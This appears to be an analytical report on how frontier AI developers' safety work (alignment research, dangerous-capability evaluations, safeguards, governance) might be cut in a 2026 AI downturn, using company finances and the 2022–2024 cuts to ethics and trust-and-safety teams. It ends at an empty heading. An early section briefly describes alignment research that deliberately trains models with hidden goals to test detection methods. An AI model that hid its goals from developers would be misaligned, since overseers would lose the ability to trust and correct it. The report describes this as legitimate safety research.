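# How frontier AI safety teams and evaluations would fare in an industry downturn

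## What frontier safety functions are and who pays for them

Frontier AI companies, of which the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees work on the risk that these models cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computer systems, or pursuing goals their developers never intended. A company's frontier safety function is the staff, computing power and procedures it devotes to these risks. Much of this work earns nothing directly, and the fall in AI share prices from October to December 2026 raises the question of what would happen to it if money ran short.

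A downturn would probably not affect every part of the safety function in the same way, so the parts need separate definitions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of research published by three leading developers, counts AI development as safe if the resulting systems are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Misuse means that a person does harm with the model's help, while an accident means that the model does harm nobody wanted. Work to prevent both falls roughly into alignment research, dangerous-capability evaluation, safeguards and monitoring, and safety governance, though one person may well work in two of these areas at once.

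### The kinds of safety work

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and to detect when it does not. In one typical task, researchers build a "model organism" of misalignment by deliberately training a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, and then check whether their detection methods find it. The output is a paper, a detection tool, or a change in how the company trains its next model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. One of them, honest AI, aims to build systems that report their beliefs and reasoning accurately, so that people can detect harmful plans more easily. The review also noted two young approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring but none of the three companies had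 published on. For those two, grants probably matter more than company budgets.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development, or give serious help with them. Evaluators might build a practice network of computers with known weaknesses, instruct the model to reach a particular machine, and record how far it gets over many attempts. They then report the scores and judge whether the model has reached a level at which the company has promised stronger protection. They have to repeat this for each new model and keep writing harder tests, because a test that every model passes is no longer informative.

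Safeguards and monitoring apply to models in use. Engineers train a classifier, a smaller model that reads requests and answers as they pass and blocks those that seek or give help with, for example, making a nerve agent. Analysts review the accounts that triggered it and close some of them. This work produces a filter that runs all day and a record of attempted abuse. The filter gets worse without maintenance because users keep looking for ways around it, whereas a paper on alignment keeps whatever value it has after its authors leave.

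Before a release, safety governance and reporting staff collect the evaluators' results, compare them with company policy and advise the leadership on whether to go ahead. The company records the decision and publishes its reasons, and the law in some places now requires part of this.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy setting out the tests and safeguards it will require at each level of model capability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outside researchers have begun to assess these policies, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a single model, usually on release, describing the tests it ran, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Readers need both documents to tell whether a company kept its commitments. A company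 could run fewer tests for each model and still publish system cards that might look much the same.

The protection of model weights should be counted separately because companies have a commercial reason to pay for it that they lack for most alignment research. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without the filters that the developer runs around it. Security engineers limit which people and machines can read the files. Theft would endanger the public, but it would also give a rival the company's most valuable asset. Security worries can also hold up the business itself, as when Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), an account of the prospectus for the company's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public.

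### People, chips and access

These kinds of work all use people, computing power and access to unreleased models, but in very different proportions. Governance relies almost entirely on people. Alignment research needs researchers and chips for training and probing models. Safeguards need chips for as long as the product is on sale, because the classifier runs on every request, and their cost rises and falls with the number of customers.

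Evaluators depend most on access to models, which only the developer can grant. They need the model before customers get it, and sometimes a version with its filters switched off, because refusals hide what the model can do. Granting access costs the developer little money, but it takes engineers' time and increases the number of people who could leak something. Without access, even a fully staffed outside evaluator can test only models that are already on sale.

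Safety research competes most directly with the rest of the company for computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research (making models stronger), safety research and customers, so a chip used for safety is unavailable for the other two. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand for this compute has historically exceeded supply. Managers of such a pool can move chips away from safety researchers without laying anyone off.

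Gan's reference case gives safety research 5 percent of compute, against 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for customers. The 5 percent is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the rest of the calibration, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, but it dissolved the team in charge within a year. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grew. If installed compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of today's stock would be little more than 1 percent of the stock two years later. If a company instead promised a share of its total compute, the amount would fall whenever it had to give up capacity.

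Gan asks whose chips should go to safety if a regulator wants to lower the risk of catastrophe with the least harm to customers. In the baseline, capability research is the better source once it uses more than about 64 percent of compute. One developer's 2026 accounts put at least 73 percent of its compute spending outside paying customers, so on those figures the chips should come from capability research. A company short of cash has to decide which use of compute to shrink, and it has a reason to protect customers that Gan's regulator does not, because customers bring in the cash.

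Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, and $3.152 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Across the whole company, computing and infrastructure cost nearly three times as much as staff. If safety work has a similar mix, a count of safety staff leaves out most of the spending.

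Automation makes headcount an even weaker measure of safety work. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the amended filing that the company increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, among much else. At the prices customers pay, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses, excluding share-based pay, in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices overstate what this use costs Anthropic, and the comparison doesn't measure the quality of automated audits. Still, a safety team at such a company could lose most of its capacity without losing any staff, or run more tests than before with a third fewer people. Determining whether a company has cut safety would therefore require checking the team's chips and model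 access as well as its jobs.

### Where the money comes from

Inside a company, safety work draws on the same money as everything else. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Customers therefore paid for most of its operations, and investors covered the rest. Google DeepMind depends on its parent company, Alphabet, for funding, and neither arrangement sets money aside for safety.

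Anthropic's legal form offers some protection for safety spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. This structure gives directors who want to protect safety spending a legal ground for doing so. But the duty to balance interests does not require a particular level of spending, and in a bad year directors could argue that the company's survival best serves its public purpose.

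Outside evaluators live on other money, chiefly from donors and governments, and a downturn would reach them by a different route.

### Neighbouring teams

Technology companies had teams for preventing harm long before frontier safety became a job. Responsible-AI teams, also called AI ethics teams, review AI products for harms such as bias, privacy loss and unfairness. Trust and safety teams set and enforce an online platform's rules on abuse and harmful content. Companies cut both kinds of team between 2022 and 2024. Those cuts are the closest precedent for what a downturn might do to frontier safety, but how closely they apply depends on the differences below. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual companies differ.

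| | Harm addressed | Typical staff | Place in the company | Who notices if the work stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Severe misuse of the most capable models, or loss of control over them | Machine-learning researchers, security specialists, biologists, policy staff | Research division, or a group close to the leadership | Outside evaluators and regulators, often late; abusers of the model, if its filters fail |
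| Responsible AI | Bias, privacy loss and unfairness in products | Social scientists, machine-learning researchers, ethicists | Research or policy, advising product teams | Affected groups, journalists and academics, after a product ships |
| Trust and safety | Abuse and harmful content on a platform | Moderators, many of them contractors; policy writers; engineers | Operations | Users and advertisers, fairly soon |

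No customer would complain on the day that alignment research or the work of responsible-AI teams stopped. Safeguards work is closer to trust and safety and uses some of the same skills. So the precedent may apply to one part of frontier safety but not another.

The boundary between AI safety and responsible AI depends partly on whose work is counted as safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which studies the split between the two research communities, draws its AI-safety papers from a list of 35 labs and from individual authors. Its sources include Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research and Meta, along with university centres and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Several of these employers have had researchers from both communities at the same time.

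### How many people do this work

The four best-known developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, do not publish how many people work on safety. When they declined to say, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate for the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (18 March 2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety, at most 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. It attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic.

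The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai counted people with generic titles, temporary fellows, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It also counted work on product security and users' mental health, which goes beyond frontier safety as defined here. But it could not identify safety staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low. Anthropic objected that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible for a company that spreads the work across teams, but a number would make it more persuasive, and all three companies again declined to give one.

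Total staff has also grown so fast that any percentage is soon out of date. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Dividing the March figure of 119 by the September total gives about 2 percent, but the two numbers are from different dates. Much of the recent hiring has been for sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that over one year the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Safety's share of staff can therefore fall during a boom even as the safety team grows, which matters when interpreting any later cut.

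Publications are another, worse measure of safety effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The safety share showed a robust decline at Anthropic but seemed to rise at OpenAI and DeepMind. Commenters pointed out that Finke had missed the separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. They also noted that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models stronger, so most of the research needed to calculate safety's share is secret. Finke accepted the omission and also doubted how closely the measure tracks real effort.

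Only rough estimates exist for the size of the wider field. An informal tally from September 2025 counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Roughly 1,000 of them worked outside the large developers. The tally's compiler searched the web for organisations and estimated staff numbers largely from their websites. The tally probably leaves out many academics and Chinese groups, and it includes some institutes where only a minority work on severe risks. It counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, a third of what Glass.ai found six months later, and much of a difference that large must come from differing definitions. The largest employer on the list was the UK AI Security Institute, with about 75 people.

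## What a downturn is, and how far one had begun by December 2026

In this report, a downturn is a sustained fall in the money available to AI developers from revenue, investors, lenders or parent companies. A fall in share prices alone is a market correction. Someone who says the AI bubble has burst may mean that share prices have fallen, that investors and lenders have become harder to persuade, that revenue has stopped growing, that a developer has collapsed or sold itself, or that the industry has built more computing power than anyone will pay for. These events often happen together, but each can happen alone and would affect a safety budget differently.

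### How the money would run short

A fall in share prices reduces what a listed developer can raise by issuing new shares and pushes private investors to offer less, though it does not reduce the cash a developer already has. It also lowers the value of pay that employees receive in shares, so a company may have to offer more cash to keep its safety researchers. These effects take months to reach a budget, and a recovery in share prices can reverse them.

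When funding is scarce, a company that spends more than it earns must cut whatever its contracts allow. Lenders also affect developers that borrow little themselves, because many data centres belong to "neoclouds", companies that borrow heavily to build specialised AI computing capacity and rent it out. If neoclouds cannot borrow, developers may get their chips late or pay more for them, and safety researchers would then compete for less computing power.

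When revenue stalls, a developer is hurt by the contracts it signed when it expected to grow. The arithmetic is covered separately below.

If a developer fails or sells itself, a creditor or a buyer decides what happens to its safety work. A buyer would presumably want the models, the customers and the best-known researchers, but would have less reason to keep a second group of evaluators alongside its own, or a second safety framework. Safety work could disappear much faster after a takeover than under gradual budget cuts.

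A glut of computing power is harder to judge because it could help safety research. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an essay written well before the 2026 sell-off, compares the AI boom with the laying of fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Cable companies believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year when it was only doubling. Several went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90 percent or more of their peak value. The ducts that carried the cable stayed useful for decades, whereas an AI data centre may last only three to five years and has few other uses. Still, companies that survived an AI crash could buy computing power at a small fraction of its former price. That would help safety researchers who are short of chips, if they kept their jobs. A developer locked into long contracts at boom prices would keep paying those prices while its rivals paid less.

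### How a 15 percent loss becomes a 43 percent cut

Suppose a developer has an income of 100 and computing costs of 65 that it cannot readily cancel. That leaves 35 for everything else, including salaries, sales, outside testing and every safety team. If income falls 15 percent, to 85, the computing bill stays at 65 and only 20 is left. The company must then cut its other spending by 43 percent (15 divided by 35).

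The percentage cut in uncommitted spending equals the percentage fall in income divided by the uncommitted share of income. If 65 percent of income is committed, each 1 percent fall in income requires a cut of nearly 3 percent in uncommitted spending. If 30 percent is committed, a 15 percent fall in income would require a cut of only 21 percent.

This can happen even if income does not fall. If income stays at 100 while the committed bill rises from 65 to 80, the remainder again drops from 35 to 20. This case fits the developers of 2026 better, because they planned for rapid growth and booked capacity years ahead, and their bills rise as suppliers deliver that capacity.

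The example is crude in at least two ways. The 43 percent is an average over all uncommitted spending, and managers could spare safety staff or cut them more than everyone else. The company also still receives the chips it has paid for. If customers leave, managers could give some of the chips that served them to safety researchers at almost no extra cost, or use them to train a better model and win the customers back. In this kind of squeeze, the company would probably cut staff and outside services first, and managers would decide how much computing power safety researchers got.

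Cash reserves let a developer delay cuts. If the developer in the example has 45 in the bank, it can draw 15 a year and keep its other spending at 35 for three years, and it has to cut only if income hasn't recovered by then. Managers may still cut earlier, for example to show investors a smaller loss before selling shares.

Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. If those costs stayed fixed, a 15 percent fall in revenue would cut what remained after paying them by a third. A fall of that size is conceivable, since two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (The New Republic, 2026). Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave while the computing bills remain. But some of the computing cost was flexible. Anthropic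 used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, according to its amended share-sale filing of 2 November, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It paid considerably more for this than for capacity under its multi-year contracts, but it can let short-term deals lapse.

### The sell-off of October to December

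The Nasdaq composite, a share index weighted towards technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and began falling soon afterwards, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). One reason was that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, which made it more expensive to borrow for data centres. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week*, a National Public Radio report, also points to turmoil at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and to the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher regulation of AI and slower building of data centres.

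In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq composite lost 10 percent, its worst week since March 2020. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large companies, was briefly 20 percent below its October record, the usual threshold for a bear market. By then an index of chip makers had fallen more than 43 percent since June. Share prices recovered somewhat in the following days but fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq composite closed at 24,186.78. It was still up 4.1 percent for the year, according to the figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

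The bond market looked worse for companies building data centres. On 25 November, bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, a large neocloud, yielded almost 18 percent. The US government was paying about 5 percent to borrow for ten years in early December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). CoreWeave's yield is a rough guide to what it would pay on new borrowing, not what it pays on bonds it has already sold. The price of insurance against default also reached records for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again on 8–9 December.

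OpenAI had trouble raising money in late 2026. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc*, drawing on American press reports, recounts that in the autumn OpenAI sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, then reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured only about $11 billion by the deadline at the end of October. It was still trying to fill the round in December, even though the reduced valuation was 47 percent above the one in March.

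Anthropic had the opposite experience a few weeks later. It listed on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), and raised $81 billion in the largest public offering to date. The shares rose 17 percent on their debut and closed the next day near the offer price. On 25 November they fell to $73.85, 11 percent below the offer price. By 3 December they were 45 percent above it, a rise of more than 60 percent in eight days. Anthropic's business probably did not change that much in eight days, so its share price is a poor guide to what its safety teams can spend. The cash from the offering matters more, although some of the $81 billion may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic had registered their shares for sale alongside its own.

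Late on 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion of annualised revenue, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast for the quarter. They blamed much of this on the cool reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2 (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted in Hindustan Times, 2026). Shares in AI companies fell around the world the next day. CoreWeave lost 12 percent, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10 percent.

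### What OpenAI earns and what Anthropic owes

Press reports in late September put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion. The December figure is much lower, probably because it was counted differently. *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a sceptical commentary reposted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, cites a Financial Times report of 8 October that the real figure was about $50 billion, not $70 billion, and that partners' gross revenue accounted for the gap. Presumably the higher number included everything that customers paid to companies reselling OpenAI's models, and the lower one only OpenAI's share. The lower figure is safer, since Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November that the company had ended September close to $50 billion. On that basis, revenue was flat for two months after growing quickly in the summer.

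Neither number comes from audited accounts. OpenAI is a private company, and its annualised measure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Anthropic's equivalent multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Such measures give early warning of a change in demand, but a good month inflates them and a rival's launch can lower them. Anthropic's filings are better evidence of what the company received. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The expensive short-term computing explains much of the swing, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations explains most of the rest.

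Counts of Anthropic's computing commitments differ even more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gave $441 billion, and others have arrived at twice that. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes part of the difference to some counts using an earlier confidential draft and others including spending that depends on conditions such as how much capacity a supplier delivers. Anthropic left the total blank when it first filed publicly in October and filled it in a week later. The latest figure, from the amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

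| Count | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, cited by The New Republic | $475 billion | Agreements over the next decade, most of them non-cancellable |
| Reuters, 29 September, cited by IBTimes UK | At least $518 billion | Draft prospectus; a decade of spending, about 80 percent of it payable regardless of use |
| Press tally, October, cited by The Indian Express | Up to $807 billion | Includes agreements that remain conditional |
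| Anthropic's filing of 2 November, in National Law Review | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases; excludes a further $150–175 billion without fixed amounts |
| Anthropic's filing of 10 November, in EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, mostly for computing, to 2045 |

The filed total is the best one to use, but for a safety budget it matters more when the payments are due. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to about $68 billion, so if revenue had stopped growing in September, a year of commitments would have used up all of it and left nothing for salaries. A good part of the bill is for one supplier, SpaceXAI, which other reports call xAI. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once it has received all the capacity it ordered, which it expected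 in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

The bill keeps rising after that. Anthropic projects that $451.6 billion of the obligations will come due before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year on average. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered. Revenue therefore has to rise by more than half from its third-quarter pace to cover the average year. This is quite possible, since revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter alone, but the company would struggle to absorb a year without growth.

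### Three developers in different positions

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its listing then added to those reserves. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) ranks its reserves at the end of June above those of every non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic's average annual commitment would exceed it by about $38 billion. Leaving all other costs aside, $131 billion would cover that gap for more than three years. Anthropic would therefore be forced to cut safety work only after a long stall, though its directors could choose to cut it at any time.

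OpenAI has almost the same reserve but is in a much weaker position. It said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a projection that it will burn $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate the money would last a little under three years, but the rate will rise because OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year against $50 billion of annualised revenue, which would use up the reserve within the first year. The payments probably start lower and rise, and no public filing confirms the $750 billion. Even so, OpenAI needs either very fast growth or repeated new funding, and in late 2026 it was having trouble with both. It reportedly told investors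 to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's.

Alphabet can fund Google DeepMind from its other businesses and does not need to find venture investors every few months. It kept raising its investment plans through October, though its shares fell in November to about 35 percent below their midyear level. A safety team at DeepMind is therefore much less exposed to a funding shortage than one at OpenAI. But Alphabet has many other uses for staff and chips, and could move them away from safety work even when money is not short. DeepMind has no investors of its own to turn to if Alphabet reduces its support.

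These companies depend on one another financially. SpaceXAI sells computing power to Anthropic, a rival model developer, so part of its income depends on Anthropic's customers. Nvidia invests in AI companies and lends to them, and they use the money to buy its chips. If one large buyer stopped paying, its suppliers would lose income just as their lenders were becoming nervous, and a downturn at one developer could affect the safety budgets of others.

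### Correction or downturn

There is a good case that investors only corrected prices that had risen too far. Hank Smith of Haverford Trust, an investment firm, told National Public Radio that the AI trade rests on companies such as Meta and Apple, which he doesn't expect to go out of business as many dot-com firms did in 2000. Nvidia reported strong results during the worst week, and Dell raised its forecasts for the third time this year. Computing power also seemed far from oversupplied, at least until September, since Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice. OpenAI's stall may be partly due to customers moving to competitors. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different companies' models, OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic's rose to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 and then fell back to the mid-30s. If customers were switching, the industry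 could still have been growing while OpenAI stood still.

The trouble with this case is that the developers' contracts assume growth, so a correction that makes investors cautious for a year could do real harm even if revenue did not fall. Smith himself thought AI might stay out of favour through 2027. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, attributed the autumn's falls to fears that AI earns less than investors hoped and that investment will shrink as a result. The evidence up to 4 December supports something in between. Share prices had corrected, neoclouds faced much higher borrowing costs, and one leading developer had flat revenue and a half-filled funding round, though another had just raised $81 billion from its share offering. No frontier developer had collapsed in the sell-off, and the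 industry-wide fall in funds that would count as a downturn had not yet appeared.

The reports of the sell-off cited above also do not link it to a cut in safety staff, testing or computing power at any frontier developer. This is only weak evidence that no cut took place, because financial reporters had little reason to ask and a company can move chips away from safety researchers without announcing it. Two months is also a short time for lower share prices to affect budgets. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in the last quarter alone. Losing money at that rate while preparing to list in 2027 gives the company an obvious motive to look for savings, but nobody has yet shown that it would cut safety work.

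## The 2022–2024 cuts, counted firm by firm

The precedent for such cuts is from 2022 to 2024, when Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Google and the Amazon-owned video platform Twitch laid off tens of thousands of people between them. Reporters found cuts to AI ethics or trust-and-safety staff at all five.

News coverage gave the impression that companies cut these teams first and hardest. One way to check is to calculate the relative cut, which is the percentage of safety staff a company lost divided by the percentage of all staff it lost. A relative cut of 1 means that safety staff lost jobs at the same rate as the company overall, and 2 means they lost jobs at twice that rate.

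The count depends on what is considered a loss, and layoff figures include only dismissals. Some companies dismissed people, while others dispersed a team by closing it and moving its members into product groups. A team can also lose authority when its members keep their jobs but can no longer get a product changed or delayed.

### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, shortly before its first mass layoff. The team's roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists had looked for possible harms in Meta's products since 2018. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Taylor reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022) that most would move to other roles, but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. Meta said it preferred separate teams for specific issues over one central team, according to GamesIndustry.biz's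 *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*.

Meta said that by March 2023 most of the team's former members still worked at the company, now directly with product teams (Bove 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Nearly half could therefore have left. Meta cut 13 percent of its workforce in 2022, according to the Wall Street Journal. If the whole team counts as lost, its cut was 7.7 times the company-wide rate (100 divided by 13). If only the people who left count, the ratio was below 4 and may have been close to zero.

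Meta's separate Responsible AI team lasted longer. The company moved the team's staff closer to the product groups in 2022 and disbanded the team in November 2023. Most members joined the group that builds generative-AI products, and the rest went to the AI infrastructure division, according to Verdict, which drew on a report by The Information. A Meta spokesman said they would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company (IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*). Neither account mentions a dismissal, so the relative cut in jobs was zero, although Meta no longer had a central team for this work.

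Meta's trust-and-safety operation was far larger and is harder to count. AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past* quotes CNBC as reporting that Meta ended the contracts of about 200 content moderators in January 2023. CNBC also reported layoffs of at least 16 people in Instagram's well-being group and more than 100 in jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility. During the layoffs, Meta told KQED that it still had over 40,000 people working on safety and security. The cuts CNBC reported total less than 1 percent of 40,000, which would put the relative cut below 0.1.

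That comparison understates Meta's cuts. CNBC's cases, drawn partly from government filings, are a minimum, and Meta refused to tell KQED how many safety staff it had laid off. A further round of layoffs in May 2023 reached teams that handled content moderation, policy and regulation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *As Meta keeps cutting jobs, some warn misinformation could surge*. The 40,000 almost certainly includes many contractors. *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, cites the judgement that Meta's 21,000 layoffs had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety work.

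The cuts also affected projects, and staff counts don't include those losses. According to AllSides' *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023), Meta's engineers spent half a year building a tool that would let outside fact-checkers add comments at the top of questionable articles. It was ready to launch in late 2022, but Meta dropped it.

### Twitter, later X

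Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 4 November the company dismissed about half its employees. Yoel Roth, then its head of safety and integrity, wrote that the trust-and-safety organisation had lost about 15 percent of its staff and that front-line moderators were the least affected (Shibu, Reuters). On those figures the relative cut was 0.3, so trust-and-safety staff were much less likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs that day.

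Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied bias in the platform's algorithms and had offered prizes to outsiders who could find it. Twitter laid off the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, and all but one of its 18 members, according to a Washington Post report that Prasashan republished. Gizmodo found about half a dozen of them saying on Twitter at the time that they had been laid off. The last member left later that month (Business Insider). If 17 of the 18 went in the first round, the relative cut was 1.9, and the maximum is 2 at a company that lays off half its staff.

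The trust-and-safety staff did not stay protected for long. About a week later, Twitter dismissed a large number of the contractors it relied on heavily to track hate speech and other harmful content, Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported for the Associated Press. The journalist Casey Newton estimated that Twitter had cut roughly 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, or 80 percent, though the company did not confirm this. Roth had put the front-line moderation staff at more than 2,000 (Fortune (2022)), so many of the 5,500 probably did other work, and the share of moderators cut may not have been 80 percent. In January 2023 Twitter dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region, according to unnamed sources in Fortune (2023).

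The best figures came a year later from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published information supplied by the company, by then called X. According to eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X had cut its trust-and-safety staff worldwide by a third since October 2022, its safety engineers by 80 percent, the moderators it employed directly by more than half, and its public policy staff by almost 80 percent. X had a motive to understate these cuts, so the large figures are more credible.

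Musk had cut three-quarters of X's workforce by March 2023, according to the Washington Post. Dividing each safety group's percentage cut by that company-wide cut gives 0.4 for all trust-and-safety staff, at least 0.7 for employed moderators and 1.1 for safety engineers. The safety and company-wide figures may not cover the same months, but X seems to have cut a much smaller share of its safety staff than of its whole workforce, and a slightly larger share of its safety engineers.

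But that total probably includes contractors as well as X's own employees. The numbers of engineers and employed moderators fell by far more than a third, so the rest of the trust-and-safety staff must have fallen by less. X specified that its moderator figure covered people it employed directly, which implies that it also used contract moderators, who probably make up much of the rest. The three-quarters cut seems to describe only X's own employees. If so, the 0.4 ratio compares a group that includes many contractors with a workforce that excludes them. Among X's own employees, safety staff probably did little better than the company average.

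Roth's first-day figure of 15 percent was less than half the eventual fall of a third, if both used the same base. Anyone who stopped counting in the first week of November would have concluded that Twitter had largely spared the function.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams apply the company's AI principles and created a role-playing game to help designers consider the harms a product might cause. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes what happened next, based on employees' accounts and a recording of a meeting. In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised the team and left it with about seven people. Most of the others transferred elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, assured them that the team was "evolving"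 and that its central hub was handing responsibilities to the product teams. On 6 March 2023 he called the remaining members to an online meeting, where they learned that the company was eliminating the team.

These last layoffs were part of a round of 10,000 across Microsoft. A spokesman told the Washington Post that fewer than 10 people lost their jobs when the team closed and that some former members had joined other groups working on responsible AI.

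Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI, and said that "hundreds" of employees across the company worked on these issues. In *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, Duffy's CNN report from spring 2023, Microsoft said it had also set up new responsible-AI teams that had grown considerably. But the closed team had helped product staff in a way the office did not. One former employee told Platformer that staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how.

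### Twitch, Google and Snap

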